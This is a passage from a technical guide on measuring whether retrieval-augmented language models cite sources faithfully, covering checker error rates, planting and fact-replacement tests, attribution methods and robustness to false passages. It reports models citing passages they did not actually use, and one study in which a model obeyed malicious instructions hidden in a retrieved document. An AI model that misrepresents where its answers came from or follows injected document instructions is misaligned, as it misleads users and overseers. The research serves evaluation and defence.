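The obvious alternative is a stronger model. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate support from 0 to 1 on 120 sentences from each of the four datasets, half of them supported:

| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of the eight checkers |
|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| LFQA | 0.878 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.794 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 0.731 | 0.618 |

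The judge scored above chance on every dataset, and its lead on ExpertQA suggests that the human labels there contain a signal that a better checker can detect. However, it wasn't the best on every dataset, and it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic checkers. It also gave no usable score for 72 of the 480 sentences. If those were the difficult ones, its results are too favourable. Counting each missing score as 0.5 lowers its AUROC by two to three points but leaves it well above chance on every dataset.

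Agreement between two models doesn't guarantee that their labels are correct, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 to label 160 sentences as supported or unsupported. The models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 with each other (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their kappa with the human labels was only about 0.47. Opus matched the human label on 93% of the AttributedQA sentences and 58% of the ExpertQA ones.

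The largest comparison between human and model judges comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups submit systems for a shared test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on 45 systems and 36 topics, with nearly 11,000 judgments. On 22 topics, the assessors chose among three verdicts without seeing GPT-4o's choice, and they agreed with it 56% of the time. On the other 14 topics, they could see GPT-4o's verdict first, and agreement was 72%. Part of that difference probably comes from assessors deferring to the model, so people who label data for testing a checker should not see its verdicts.

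Despite the many disagreements, GPT-4o ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the assessors. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.79, so roughly nine in ten pairs of systems came out in the same order. Its scores were less accurate. On the topics that the assessors judged from scratch, GPT-4o found no support in 18% of cases and the assessors in 35%. If partial support counts as half, average support was 64% by GPT-4o's judgments and 53% by the assessors'. A judge like this is good enough to compare two clearly different systems, but not to tell a customer what share of sentences the sources support.

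*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with longer questions and GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. This model also ranked whole systems much as the assessors did, but it was less consistent with them on individual questions. Its practical advantage is that anyone can download it, so whoever runs it decides when it changes.

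Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disputed cases to another human judge, who had not seen the earlier verdicts. On the topics that assessors had judged from scratch, this judge sided with GPT-4o in 51% of the disputes and with the assessor in 31%. GPT-4o had sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or marked a sentence as partially supported merely because the passage was on the same theme. The assessors had overlooked statements in the middle of long passages, and had apparently sometimes relied on their own knowledge of the topic. One extra judge can't settle whether GPT-4o was too lenient or the assessors too strict, but the result shows that a single hurried human label is a poor standard for testing a checker.

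D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025), in *YESciEval*, describe an "optimism bias" that makes language models too generous when they grade answers to scientific questions. They try to reduce it with detailed scoring rubrics and reinforcement learning, and they publish deliberately worsened answers for testing judges. A builder can run a similar test with little effort by changing a number or deleting a qualification in a supported sentence and checking whether the score drops.

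### What a high correlation can hide

Schimanski and colleagues validated their attributability score against human and GPT-4 judgments. The score correlated at 0.821 with the human judgments and 0.917 with GPT-4's, while the human and GPT-4 judgments correlated at 0.871 with each other.

These figures don't measure agreement on individual sentences. For the human comparison, the researchers took eight models, four of them fine-tuned, and had one annotator assess ten answers from each model on each of four test sets. They then correlated the annotator's 32 averages with the checker's. The models ranged from untuned ones that rarely cited properly to GPT-4, and such a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. Adding ten points to each of the checker's averages would not change the correlation. The result supports using the score to rank models that differ widely in quality,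 which is mostly how the paper uses it.

In a separate check of single sentences, two annotators examined 300 that both AttrScore models had accepted while filtering training data. Both annotators found support for 94% of them, both found none for 2%, and they disagreed on the rest. One of the wrongly accepted sentences listed the main organs of the digestive system but left out the liver, gallbladder and pancreas, which its source had included. Because the check covered only accepted sentences, it doesn't show how many supported sentences the two models rejected.

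### How checker errors distort a score

To correct a score, a builder needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of supported sentences that the checker accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. If p is the true share of supported sentences, the measured share m is:

m = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose that a checker has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and that the sources support 70% of a system's sentences. The measured score is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69, which is close to the true value only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the builder then improves the system until the sources support 90% of its sentences, the measured score rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83, a gain of 14 points when the real gain is 20.

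Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the improved system, the formula gives (0.83 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.9, which is the correct value. The formula is useless when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the checker then accepts unsupported sentences about as often as supported ones.

The accuracy of the corrected score depends on the two error rates, which are estimated from a limited number of labelled sentences. If a builder labels 200 sentences and 60 of them are unsupported, a measured specificity of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. The measured 69% corresponds to a true share of 65% if the specificity is 0.7, and 74% if it is 0.9.

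The correction also assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same after the system changes, which may not be true. Suppose fine-tuning replaces crude errors with subtle overstatements, which are harder to detect, and the checker's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If true support is still 70%, the measured score rises from 69% to 75%. Correcting that score with the old error rates gives 79%, which makes the false improvement look larger.

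Requiring two checkers to agree that a sentence is supported, as Schimanski and colleagues do, reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If two checkers had the error rates above and made errors independently, together they would accept only 4% of unsupported sentences, but also only 81% of supported ones. A system with 90% of its sentences truly supported would score about 73%. In practice, two similar models will make some of the same errors, so both effects will be smaller.

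### A procedure for choosing a checker

Ding and colleagues recommend comparing candidate checkers on human-labelled examples from the target data. The steps below do this and also take the other findings into account.

1. Collect about 400 sentences with their cited passages, using real questions from the field and answers from the systems under test. Include a weak system, because a good one may produce too few unsupported sentences to measure specificity.

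2. Ask two people who know the field to label each sentence independently, without any checker's verdict in view. Write down what background knowledge they may assume, have a third person settle disagreements, and record how often the first two disagreed. If experts often disagree about a kind of sentence, a checker's score on it means little.

3. Run several checkers on half of the sample. MiniCheck, BERTScore and a prompted language model are a reasonable starting set, because they work differently and none of them is expensive to try at this scale. Compare their AUROC, and test them on supported sentences with a deliberate error added, such as a changed dose or a missing "may".

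4. Choose a checker and set its threshold on the same half. AUROC says nothing about where the threshold should be, and MiniCheck's default of 0.5 may not suit the field. Where a false acceptance could harm someone, a stricter threshold is worth some false rejections.

5. Measure sensitivity and specificity on the other half, since the chosen checker will look slightly too good on the sentences used to choose it. Report these two figures next to every support score, with the corrected score and its margin of error.

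6. Label a fresh sample whenever the style of the answers changes, for example after fine-tuning, a new prompt, a switch to longer answers or a new type of source document. Do the same when the provider of a prompted judge updates the model. If the error rates have moved, rescore the old answers and the new ones with the same checker, and correct each set with its own error rates before comparing them.

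## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A support checker only compares the sentence with the page, so it can't detect post-rationalisation. Researchers test whether the model used the page by changing what the model receives and checking whether the answer or the citation also changes.

### What a faithful citation should withstand

For Wallat and colleagues, a faithful citation names a retrieved document that supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A log of the retrieved documents and a support checker can deal with the first two requirements, but the output alone doesn't reveal the causal effect. Wallat and colleagues therefore suggest two conditions that every faithful citation should meet:

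1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write a different statement or arrive at the old one by another route, such as a second document or its own memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

Both conditions are necessary for a citation to be faithful, so a citation that breaks either one is suspect, but meeting both does not prove that it is faithful. The first condition is also hard to test from outside the model, because a model that repeats its old statement after the document changes may have used the original document and relied on memory only after the change.

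### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. Command R+ attaches its citations to short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the world's biggest penguin.

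The researchers collected a cited answer and copied one of the cited phrases to the end of a different document. They ran the question again with that document in the prompt and checked whether the model cited that document for the phrase. For example, the words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated page are not evidence about the size of penguins, so a model that cites the page has probably just matched the words.

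| Document that received the phrase | Question-answer pairs | Planted document cited |
|---|---|---|
| A random document, added to the prompt | 1,344 | 12% |
| A document the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 57% |
| A document the model cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages are based on fewer cases than the middle column suggests. Changing the prompt can change the answer, and the original statement reappeared in only 63 to 70% of the reruns. The 12% is 116 of 936 cases. Since 936 is about 70% of 1,344, the percentage apparently covers only the reruns in which the statement reappeared. Wallat and colleagues give no counts for the other two results. If those were calculated the same way, the 57% would be based on roughly 440 to 490 reruns and the 55% on roughly 520 to 580.

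Later writers have repeated the 57% as a general rate. Guo (2026), for example, applies it to "current attributed RAG systems" in *The Deterministic Horizon*. But it is the highest of three results for one model on one set of questions, and the researchers provoked the error by copying the model's own words into a second passage, which nobody does in normal use. The test therefore measures how easily planted text changes which passage the model cites, and the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised could be much lower. Some of the documents that the model judged relevant may also have supported the statement before the researchers added anything, in which case citing them was reasonable. Wallat and colleagues did not run a comparison without the planted phrase, so their results do not show how often this happened.

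### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan made that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. It received five passages per question and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. Since Qwen doesn't mark the words that a citation covers, Khan and Bhuyan planted whichever four consecutive words in the sentence had the most letters.

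In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Their measure subtracts the citations that the passage would have received anyway:

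Effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The second term is the control, and its value depends on which passage receives the planted words. In the main version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan use a retrieved passage that the model's original answer did not cite for this sentence. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. The model always chooses its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so it repeats its original answer. That answer does not cite the passage for this sentence, so the control is 0 by construction.

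The opposite happens if researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence, then count a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. Without planting, the model repeats its earlier answer, which cites the passage, so the control is 100%. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in all 69 control runs and in 58 of 69 planted runs (84%), so planting reduced the citations. Without the control, the 84% would look like severe post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence whose words they had planted, the control was 0 of 69 and the planted result was 9 of 69 (13%).

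Nobody can predict the control result for a random passage from another question, because both the passage and the planted words are new to the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan measured it across all their models and found 17 citations in 7,625 runs, or 0.2%.

Wallat and colleagues' 12% for random documents therefore probably needs little correction, and it is close to the 10.8% for Khan and Bhuyan's base model on Natural Questions. For relevant but uncited passages, however, the two experiments gave very different results, 57% and 14.0%. They used different models, planted phrases of different lengths and counted different reruns, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

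The table gives the main result for the base model and for three search agents that other groups trained from it. NQ is Natural Questions. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
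| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. This fits NQ and HAGRID, though QAMPARI is nearer one in eleven. "Unfaithful" also claims too much, since these are citations that moved after an intervention, and in the Ledger case the original citation was good. The low rate on RAGTruth is another reason not to treat any single figure as a property of a model. RAGTruth has both longer answers and different passages, and four question sets are too few to show which difference lowers the rate.

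Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage does contain the planted words. This objection is stronger against their test than against the original one, because four words from a short sentence can contain most of its claim, while "Emperor penguin" is not a claim. However, the prompt still includes a passage that supports the whole sentence, and a careful writer would prefer it. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check the moved citations by hand, which would have shown how many of the altered passages a reader would accept as support.

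### Training for correct answers

The developers of the three agents had trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on citations. Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether the training would improve the agents' citations anyway.

Khan and Bhuyan found no sign of it. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the base model on any question set. R-Search had a higher rate on all four, and the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant (3.0 percentage points, 95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). That result is fairly fragile, because it was no longer significant when they planted the words in random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

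The study rules out only a large improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. On NQ, a drop of that size would have halved the base model's rate, so the study could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter or a third.

The study also tested the agents under conditions they weren't trained for. Their developers had trained them to search repeatedly, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages without searching. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, and the questions it skipped may have been the hardest to cite sources for. The study also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further training on search data, because it didn't include a fourth model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

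### Looking inside the model

The planting test suggests that models choose citations partly by matching words. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to look for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a model processes a prompt, each layer calculates a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching copies some activations from one run into another to find which ones affect a particular behaviour.

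Van Dort and Heuss ran each question twice. In one run, the prompt contained a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" for a question about Uganda's capital. In the other, it contained an irrelevant sentence of the same form. After the word "Kampala" in its answer, the model tended to open a citation bracket in the first run and to end the sentence in the second. The researchers then repeated one run with selected activations from the other and calculated:

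Score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop. A score of 1 means that the activations copied into the irrelevant run fully restored the citation, and a score of 0 means that they had no effect.

The most revealing activations were those for "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was worded identically in both runs, swapping the activations at that one word could restore or remove the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that early layers detect that the question and the document name the same entity, and that later layers use this match to determine whether the model cites the document. Many components in the middle layers contribute. Disrupting a single one could remove over 60% of the citing behaviour, but none could reliably produce a citation on its own. The activations at the answer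 word, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. One would expect them to matter more if the model cited the document because it had just taken the answer from it.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite may run in parallel with producing the answer and rely on a shallow rule. The claim that the two run in parallel is plausible but unproven, since they did not trace how the model produces the answer. The claim about a shallow rule depends heavily on their choice of irrelevant documents. Those were sentences of the same form about other things, so checking for "Uganda" was enough to tell the documents apart. A harder test would use a document that names Uganda but not its capital, much like the page about Berlin's night-life in Wallat and colleagues' example.

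The components control citing, at least on simple questions. When van Dort and Heuss raised the output of the components that favour citing to 1.2 times normal, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had previously missed and lost almost no correct answers. Reducing another group's output to 0.6 times normal removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

The same components had much less effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. Before the intervention, the model cited exactly the required documents for 0.1% of 6,808 questions, and multiplying them by 1.2 raised this to 2.4%. At a slightly stronger setting, responses with both a correct answer and the correct citations rose from 4 to 124, which is still under 2% of the questions. These results were low partly because the scoring missed citations such as "from Document 1". So far, the method can help researchers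 study how one small model cites, but builders can't yet use it to certify that an individual citation is faithful.

### Removing sources

Another approach is to remove a source and see whether the model would still write the sentence. The simplest version, called leave-one-out, removes one source at a time and records how far the probability of the original sentence falls. It needs one extra run per source, which takes a lot of compute when the prompt is long.

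Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, needed far fewer runs. Their method, also called ContextCite, usually treats each sentence of the prompt's documents as a source and works as follows:

1. Draw a random selection of the sources, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Measure p, the probability that the model would write the original statement from this selection, and convert it to the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)).
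3. Repeat this, typically 32 times, and fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the list of sources present. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes the weights of unimportant sources to zero.
4. Read the weight of each source as its score.

Thirty-two runs can be enough even for a prompt of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few of those sentences. In one example, the question was which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The two passages that scored highest for the answer, Steven Wilson, were one about his 2011 album and one listing the bands he had worked with.

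Explaining one answer this way still takes about 32 times as much compute as writing it. Later methods try to predict the effect of removal with less compute. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller model as a stand-in, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits a model to the effects of removal in advance. SelfCite, a training method, uses the effect of removal as a reward.

All these methods have trouble when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose that two passages both state that seawater expands as it warms. The model writes the sentence with a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is in the prompt, and 0.2 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero, because removing either one alone changes nothing. A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives each passage a weight of 1.79 on the logit scale, and its predictions are wrong throughout:

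| Passages in the prompt | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Only one | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Random removal therefore does better than leave-one-out here, since it at least detects that the passages matter. But if the model cited the first passage, neither method can show whether it took the sentence from that passage or the other. Removal tests whether the model needed a source, and a model can use a source it didn't need. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear model to fail in such cases and recommend testing its predictions on a few selections left out of the fitting. Duplicates are common because a retriever looking for the best matches to a question often returns several passages with the same answer.

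Parametric knowledge acts like another copy of the fact, one that the test can't remove. If the model learned in training that seawater expands, the sentence remains likely without any passage, and a correct citation gets a low score. The test can also give a high score to a citation the model didn't use. A model that follows an instruction to abstain without evidence may drop a sentence when its passage is removed, even if it had written the sentence from memory.

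Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another problem with consecutive sentences. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", removing the source may not affect the second sentence, because the model can still calculate the age from the first.

### Changing the fact

Replacing a fact avoids some of these difficulties, because the passages and the model's memory then lead to different answers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers that contained a number also found in the passages, usually a year. They changed that number to a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

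When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967". The date is false, but the model clearly used the passages. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model answered that the empire began in 1037 but still cited two of the passages.

Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory by this measure. The rate generally rose with size within the Qwen family, but Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

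The rate depends on how believable the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller change is the fairer test. Even then, a model may have used the original passage and answered from memory only when the edited one looked wrong. Wallat and colleagues' first condition allows this.

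Small oversights in the editing can also change the results. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the true value there. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

They then tested whether ContextCite could identify the claims from memory without editing any facts. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.507, practically chance, although the estimate is imprecise because only 35 claims came from memory. Comparing the model's confidence in the disputed number with and without the passages worked better, but it mostly detected what the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it still followed the edited passages in 191 of those, so knowing a fact is poor evidence that the model answered from memory.

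Support checkers also did no better than chance, which suggests that they overlook a changed year. Abbas and colleagues instead argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good explanation for ordinary passages, but it can't explain their result, because none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that still contained the stated value. A competent checker should have rejected those claims.

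### When support is enough

When a model looks up a definition or the date of a judgment, it is enough that a trustworthy source supports the answer, so a builder should work on the support checker first.

When the retrieved passages disagree, a model that starts from a remembered answer and looks for a passage to match may ignore the passages that contradict it. Every sentence can then pass the support check while the answer as a whole misrepresents the evidence. A doctor asking whether a treatment works needs to know that the model considered the negative trials as well as the one it cites.

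Maintainers also need to know which sources influenced an answer. If a journal retracts an article, they need to find the answers that relied on it, including any that cite a different page. A model may also have been misled by a passage it didn't cite. Removal tests help with this kind of search, despite their weaknesses. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document and the model obeyed them, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source over 95% of the time.

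For a collection that changes, such as clinical guidelines or tax rates, the most direct test is to change facts in the builder's own documents. The new values should be plausible and should replace the old ones everywhere, including in titles, tables and duplicate passages. The builder should also leave out questions that contain the value themselves. Each answer then gives the new value, the old value, both or neither. The builder should count answers with both separately, because most users would want a model to report the edited value and warn that it looks wrong. With 400 usable answers and a model that truly answers from memory 8% of the time, the margin of error is just under three percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem, but not to rank two good systems.

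## Testing the system on irrelevant, conflicting and false sources

In the fact-changing test, a model succeeds when it repeats a false date from its passages, but a user would call that answer an error. Real collections contain outdated pages, scanning errors and passages on the wrong subject, so a builder also needs to know how the answers change when the evidence gets worse.

### Ways to damage the evidence

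The table shows six kinds of damage to the constructed question about rising sea levels. Passage A explains that seawater expands as it warms, and passage B explains that meltwater from land ice runs into the sea.

| Damage | How to produce it | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passage | Add a random passage, such as the one on wheat yields | Same answer |
| Similar passage without the answer | Add a high-ranking search result, such as the one on floating sea ice | Same answer |
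| Contradiction | Keep A and add "Seawater contracts as it warms" | A report that the passages disagree |
| False fact | Replace A with "Seawater contracts as it warms" | Disputed |
| Corrupted number | Change "4 mm a year" to "40 mm a year" in a passage | Disputed |
| Changed order | Shuffle the passages | Same answer |

To measure distraction, a tester should add passages to the prompt, or replace only those that don't support the answer. If the wheat passage replaces passage A, the prompt loses half of its evidence, and a lower score may reflect only that loss.

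Citation scores measure support and not truth, so the tester also needs to know the true answer and should report accuracy next to support.

### Irrelevant passages

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a benchmark called RGB that many later tests resemble. It covers four abilities:

- **Noise robustness:** finding the answer among passages on the same subject that don't contain it.
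- **Negative rejection:** declining to answer when no passage contains the answer.
- **Information integration:** combining facts from several passages.
- **Counterfactual robustness:** noticing a false fact after a warning that the passages may contain some.

For the first three, Chen and colleagues wrote questions from recent news, so that models couldn't know the answers from training. A typical noisy passage for a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature is a report on the 2021 prize. In English, ChatGPT's accuracy was 96.3% without noise, 90.0% when 60% of the passages were noise, and 76.0% when 80% were. Also in 2023, *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* reported that random passages reduced performance sharply, and that even a strong retriever made the results worse on two question sets. Small entailment models could identify many of the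 irrelevant passages, so they could serve as filters.

Newer models lose less accuracy to this kind of noise. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) reran RGB in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy did not decline as the noise rose to 80%, while the older GPT-3.5's accuracy fell a lot.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, June 2026) seems to contradict this, but the loss of evidence from the prompts is enough to explain the whole drop in its scores. Muthyam put 500 questions to FLAN-T5-base, a small older model, and replaced each retrieved passage with a random one at a probability of 10, 20 or 30%. The mean F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, fell by about 19%, from 0.548 to 0.442. The share of prompts that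 still contained the expected answer also fell by about 19%, from 67.2% to 54.1%.

Muthyam also varied the number of passages without adding noise. Going from two passages to five raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 69.9% to 79.6%, yet F1 peaked at three passages and was lowest at five. The extra passages may have distracted the model, but truncation could also explain the drop. The set-up cut off every prompt after 512 tokens, and the question came after the passages, so some of the longest prompts may have lost the question.

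In *TRIO*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on Search-R1, one of the search agents in Khan and Bhuyan's planting experiment. They replaced one or three of the top five passages with passages the retriever had ranked around 1,000th, and counted exact matches with the expected answer. MuSiQue and Bamboogle are sets of questions that require several facts, and TRIO-8B is Ren and colleagues' own system.

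| Passages replaced | Search-R1, MuSiQue | TRIO-8B, MuSiQue | Search-R1, Bamboogle | TRIO-8B, Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 18.6% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| One of five | 15.3% | 17.1% | 19.2% | 45.6% |
| Three of five | 1.4% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 40.0% |

Both systems lost evidence, so that alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Ren and colleagues conclude that an agent trained to reason isn't necessarily robust to noise. But the pattern is odd. One bad passage did little harm on MuSiQue but more than halved the score on Bamboogle, while three bad passages cut the MuSiQue score to almost zero (1.4%). An untuned model half the size of TRIO-8B scored 5.7% on MuSiQue after a single ordinary search, so Search-R1 may often have stopped producing a usable answer at all. Reading its outputs would settle this. An independent repeat would also help, because the developers of a competing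 system ran the comparison.

### The order of the passages

*Lost in the Middle*, an earlier study that Muthyam cites, found that models can miss relevant information because of its position in a long prompt. Muthyam's experiments don't test this. They reorder the retrieved passages, but with almost the same similarity measure as the retriever, so the order probably changed very little.

A builder can test whether passage order affects the answers by rotating the passages. With five passages, five runs put every passage in every position once. The most useful results are the accuracy for each position of the supporting passage and the share of questions that the system answers correctly in all five runs. If the prompt numbers its passages by position, the numbers change with every rotation, so the builder has to compare citations across runs by document.

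### False and contradictory documents

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (October 2026) compared how false statements and milder damage to documents affect five models. They turned each of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, into a short reference article that states the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, covering four types of damage at three levels of severity. For each of 700 test questions, a retriever supplied five documents with the same type and severity of damage, and the model chose an answer. The prompt didn't warn the models that documents might be wrong.

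The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would score 25%, and the four rows for damage are averages over the three severities.

| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
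| Corrupted number | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction added | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| False answer | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Clean and damaged mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

The five models scored almost the same with clean documents. When the documents contained false answers, every model scored lower than it had with no documents. Qwen3-32B fell furthest below its score without documents, although it had answered 83.1% of the questions correctly from memory, more than Opus 4.6. Evidently, a model can know the answer and still copy a false one. Opus 4.6 scored nearly as well with false documents as with none, which suggests that it often answered from memory.

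In the contradiction test, each article gives the correct answer and then asserts that another option is correct. Most readers would want to be told about the disagreement, but the models could only choose a letter, so they could not report it. Sonnet 4 scored lower when the contradiction was moderate (41.1%) than when it was hedged (55.7%) or bold (56.1%). A language model assigned the severity labels and no human checked them, so this difference may come from how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the moderate version. For false answers, severity made little difference.

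The small declines in the milder tests offer only limited reassurance. The irrelevant sentences appeared in an article that still stated the correct answer, and models can handle that much more easily than a separate passage that resembles evidence. Corrupting the numbers didn't change the correct option letter, so a model could still choose "C" even though the article gave the wrong figure for it. A model writing out its answer could easily have repeated the wrong figure.

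When the retriever could choose from all the versions, about 79% of the documents it returned were damaged, yet accuracy stayed fairly high. But half of the damaged versions keep the right answer, so the share of misleading documents was probably well below 79%. Yang and colleagues warn against treating this result as a worst case.

MMLU questions are probably in the models' training data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A model can reject a false article on anatomy and answer from what it learned in training, but it won't have learned a hospital's internal protocols. The test also didn't ask for citations, so a model could choose the right letter from memory and be marked correct even if it would have cited the false article. Opus 4.6, the newest of the five models, dates from February 2026 and already has successors.

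### Following a source or overruling it

A model that strictly follows its sources will repeat a false one, but if it can overrule them, it may replace a true statement with its own error. A benchmark that contains only false documents can't detect this error, because a model that ignored every document would do well on it.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) generated 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and asked six models each question with and without a passage. They then changed the answer in the passage by varying amounts, for example multiplying a number by factors from 0.1 to 10.

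In one case, the reference passage gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the passage and 30 mg with it. When the dose in the passage was changed to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when it was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. Across the dataset, models were less likely to accept a value the further it was from the answer they gave without the passage. They were therefore best at resisting absurd errors, which a human reader is also most likely to catch.

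| Model | Followed the passage when only its own answer was right | Kept its own answer when only the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Claude Opus followed about half as many false passages as GPT-4o and rejected true ones no more often. Some models are better at telling which answer is right, so following fewer false passages doesn't have to mean rejecting more true ones. These models are from 2024, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

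The quality of the collection determines which error does more harm. Suppose a model's memory and its passages disagree on 1,000 questions, and the passage is right on 950 and the memory on 50. At Claude Opus's rates, the model would wrongly keep its own answer about 40 times (4.2% of 950) and wrongly follow the passage about 16 times (31.3% of 50). In a well-kept collection, overruling correct passages would therefore cause more errors than following wrong ones, even though the model rarely overrules them.

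FaithEval, a benchmark of 4,992 questions with passages, defines correct answers differently from ClashEval. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests that includes FaithEval, the right reply is "unknown" when the passages lack the answer and "conflict" when they contradict each other. When a passage contains a false claim, the model should follow the passage. That would be an error in ClashEval, so a model needs instructions about which behaviour the user wants.

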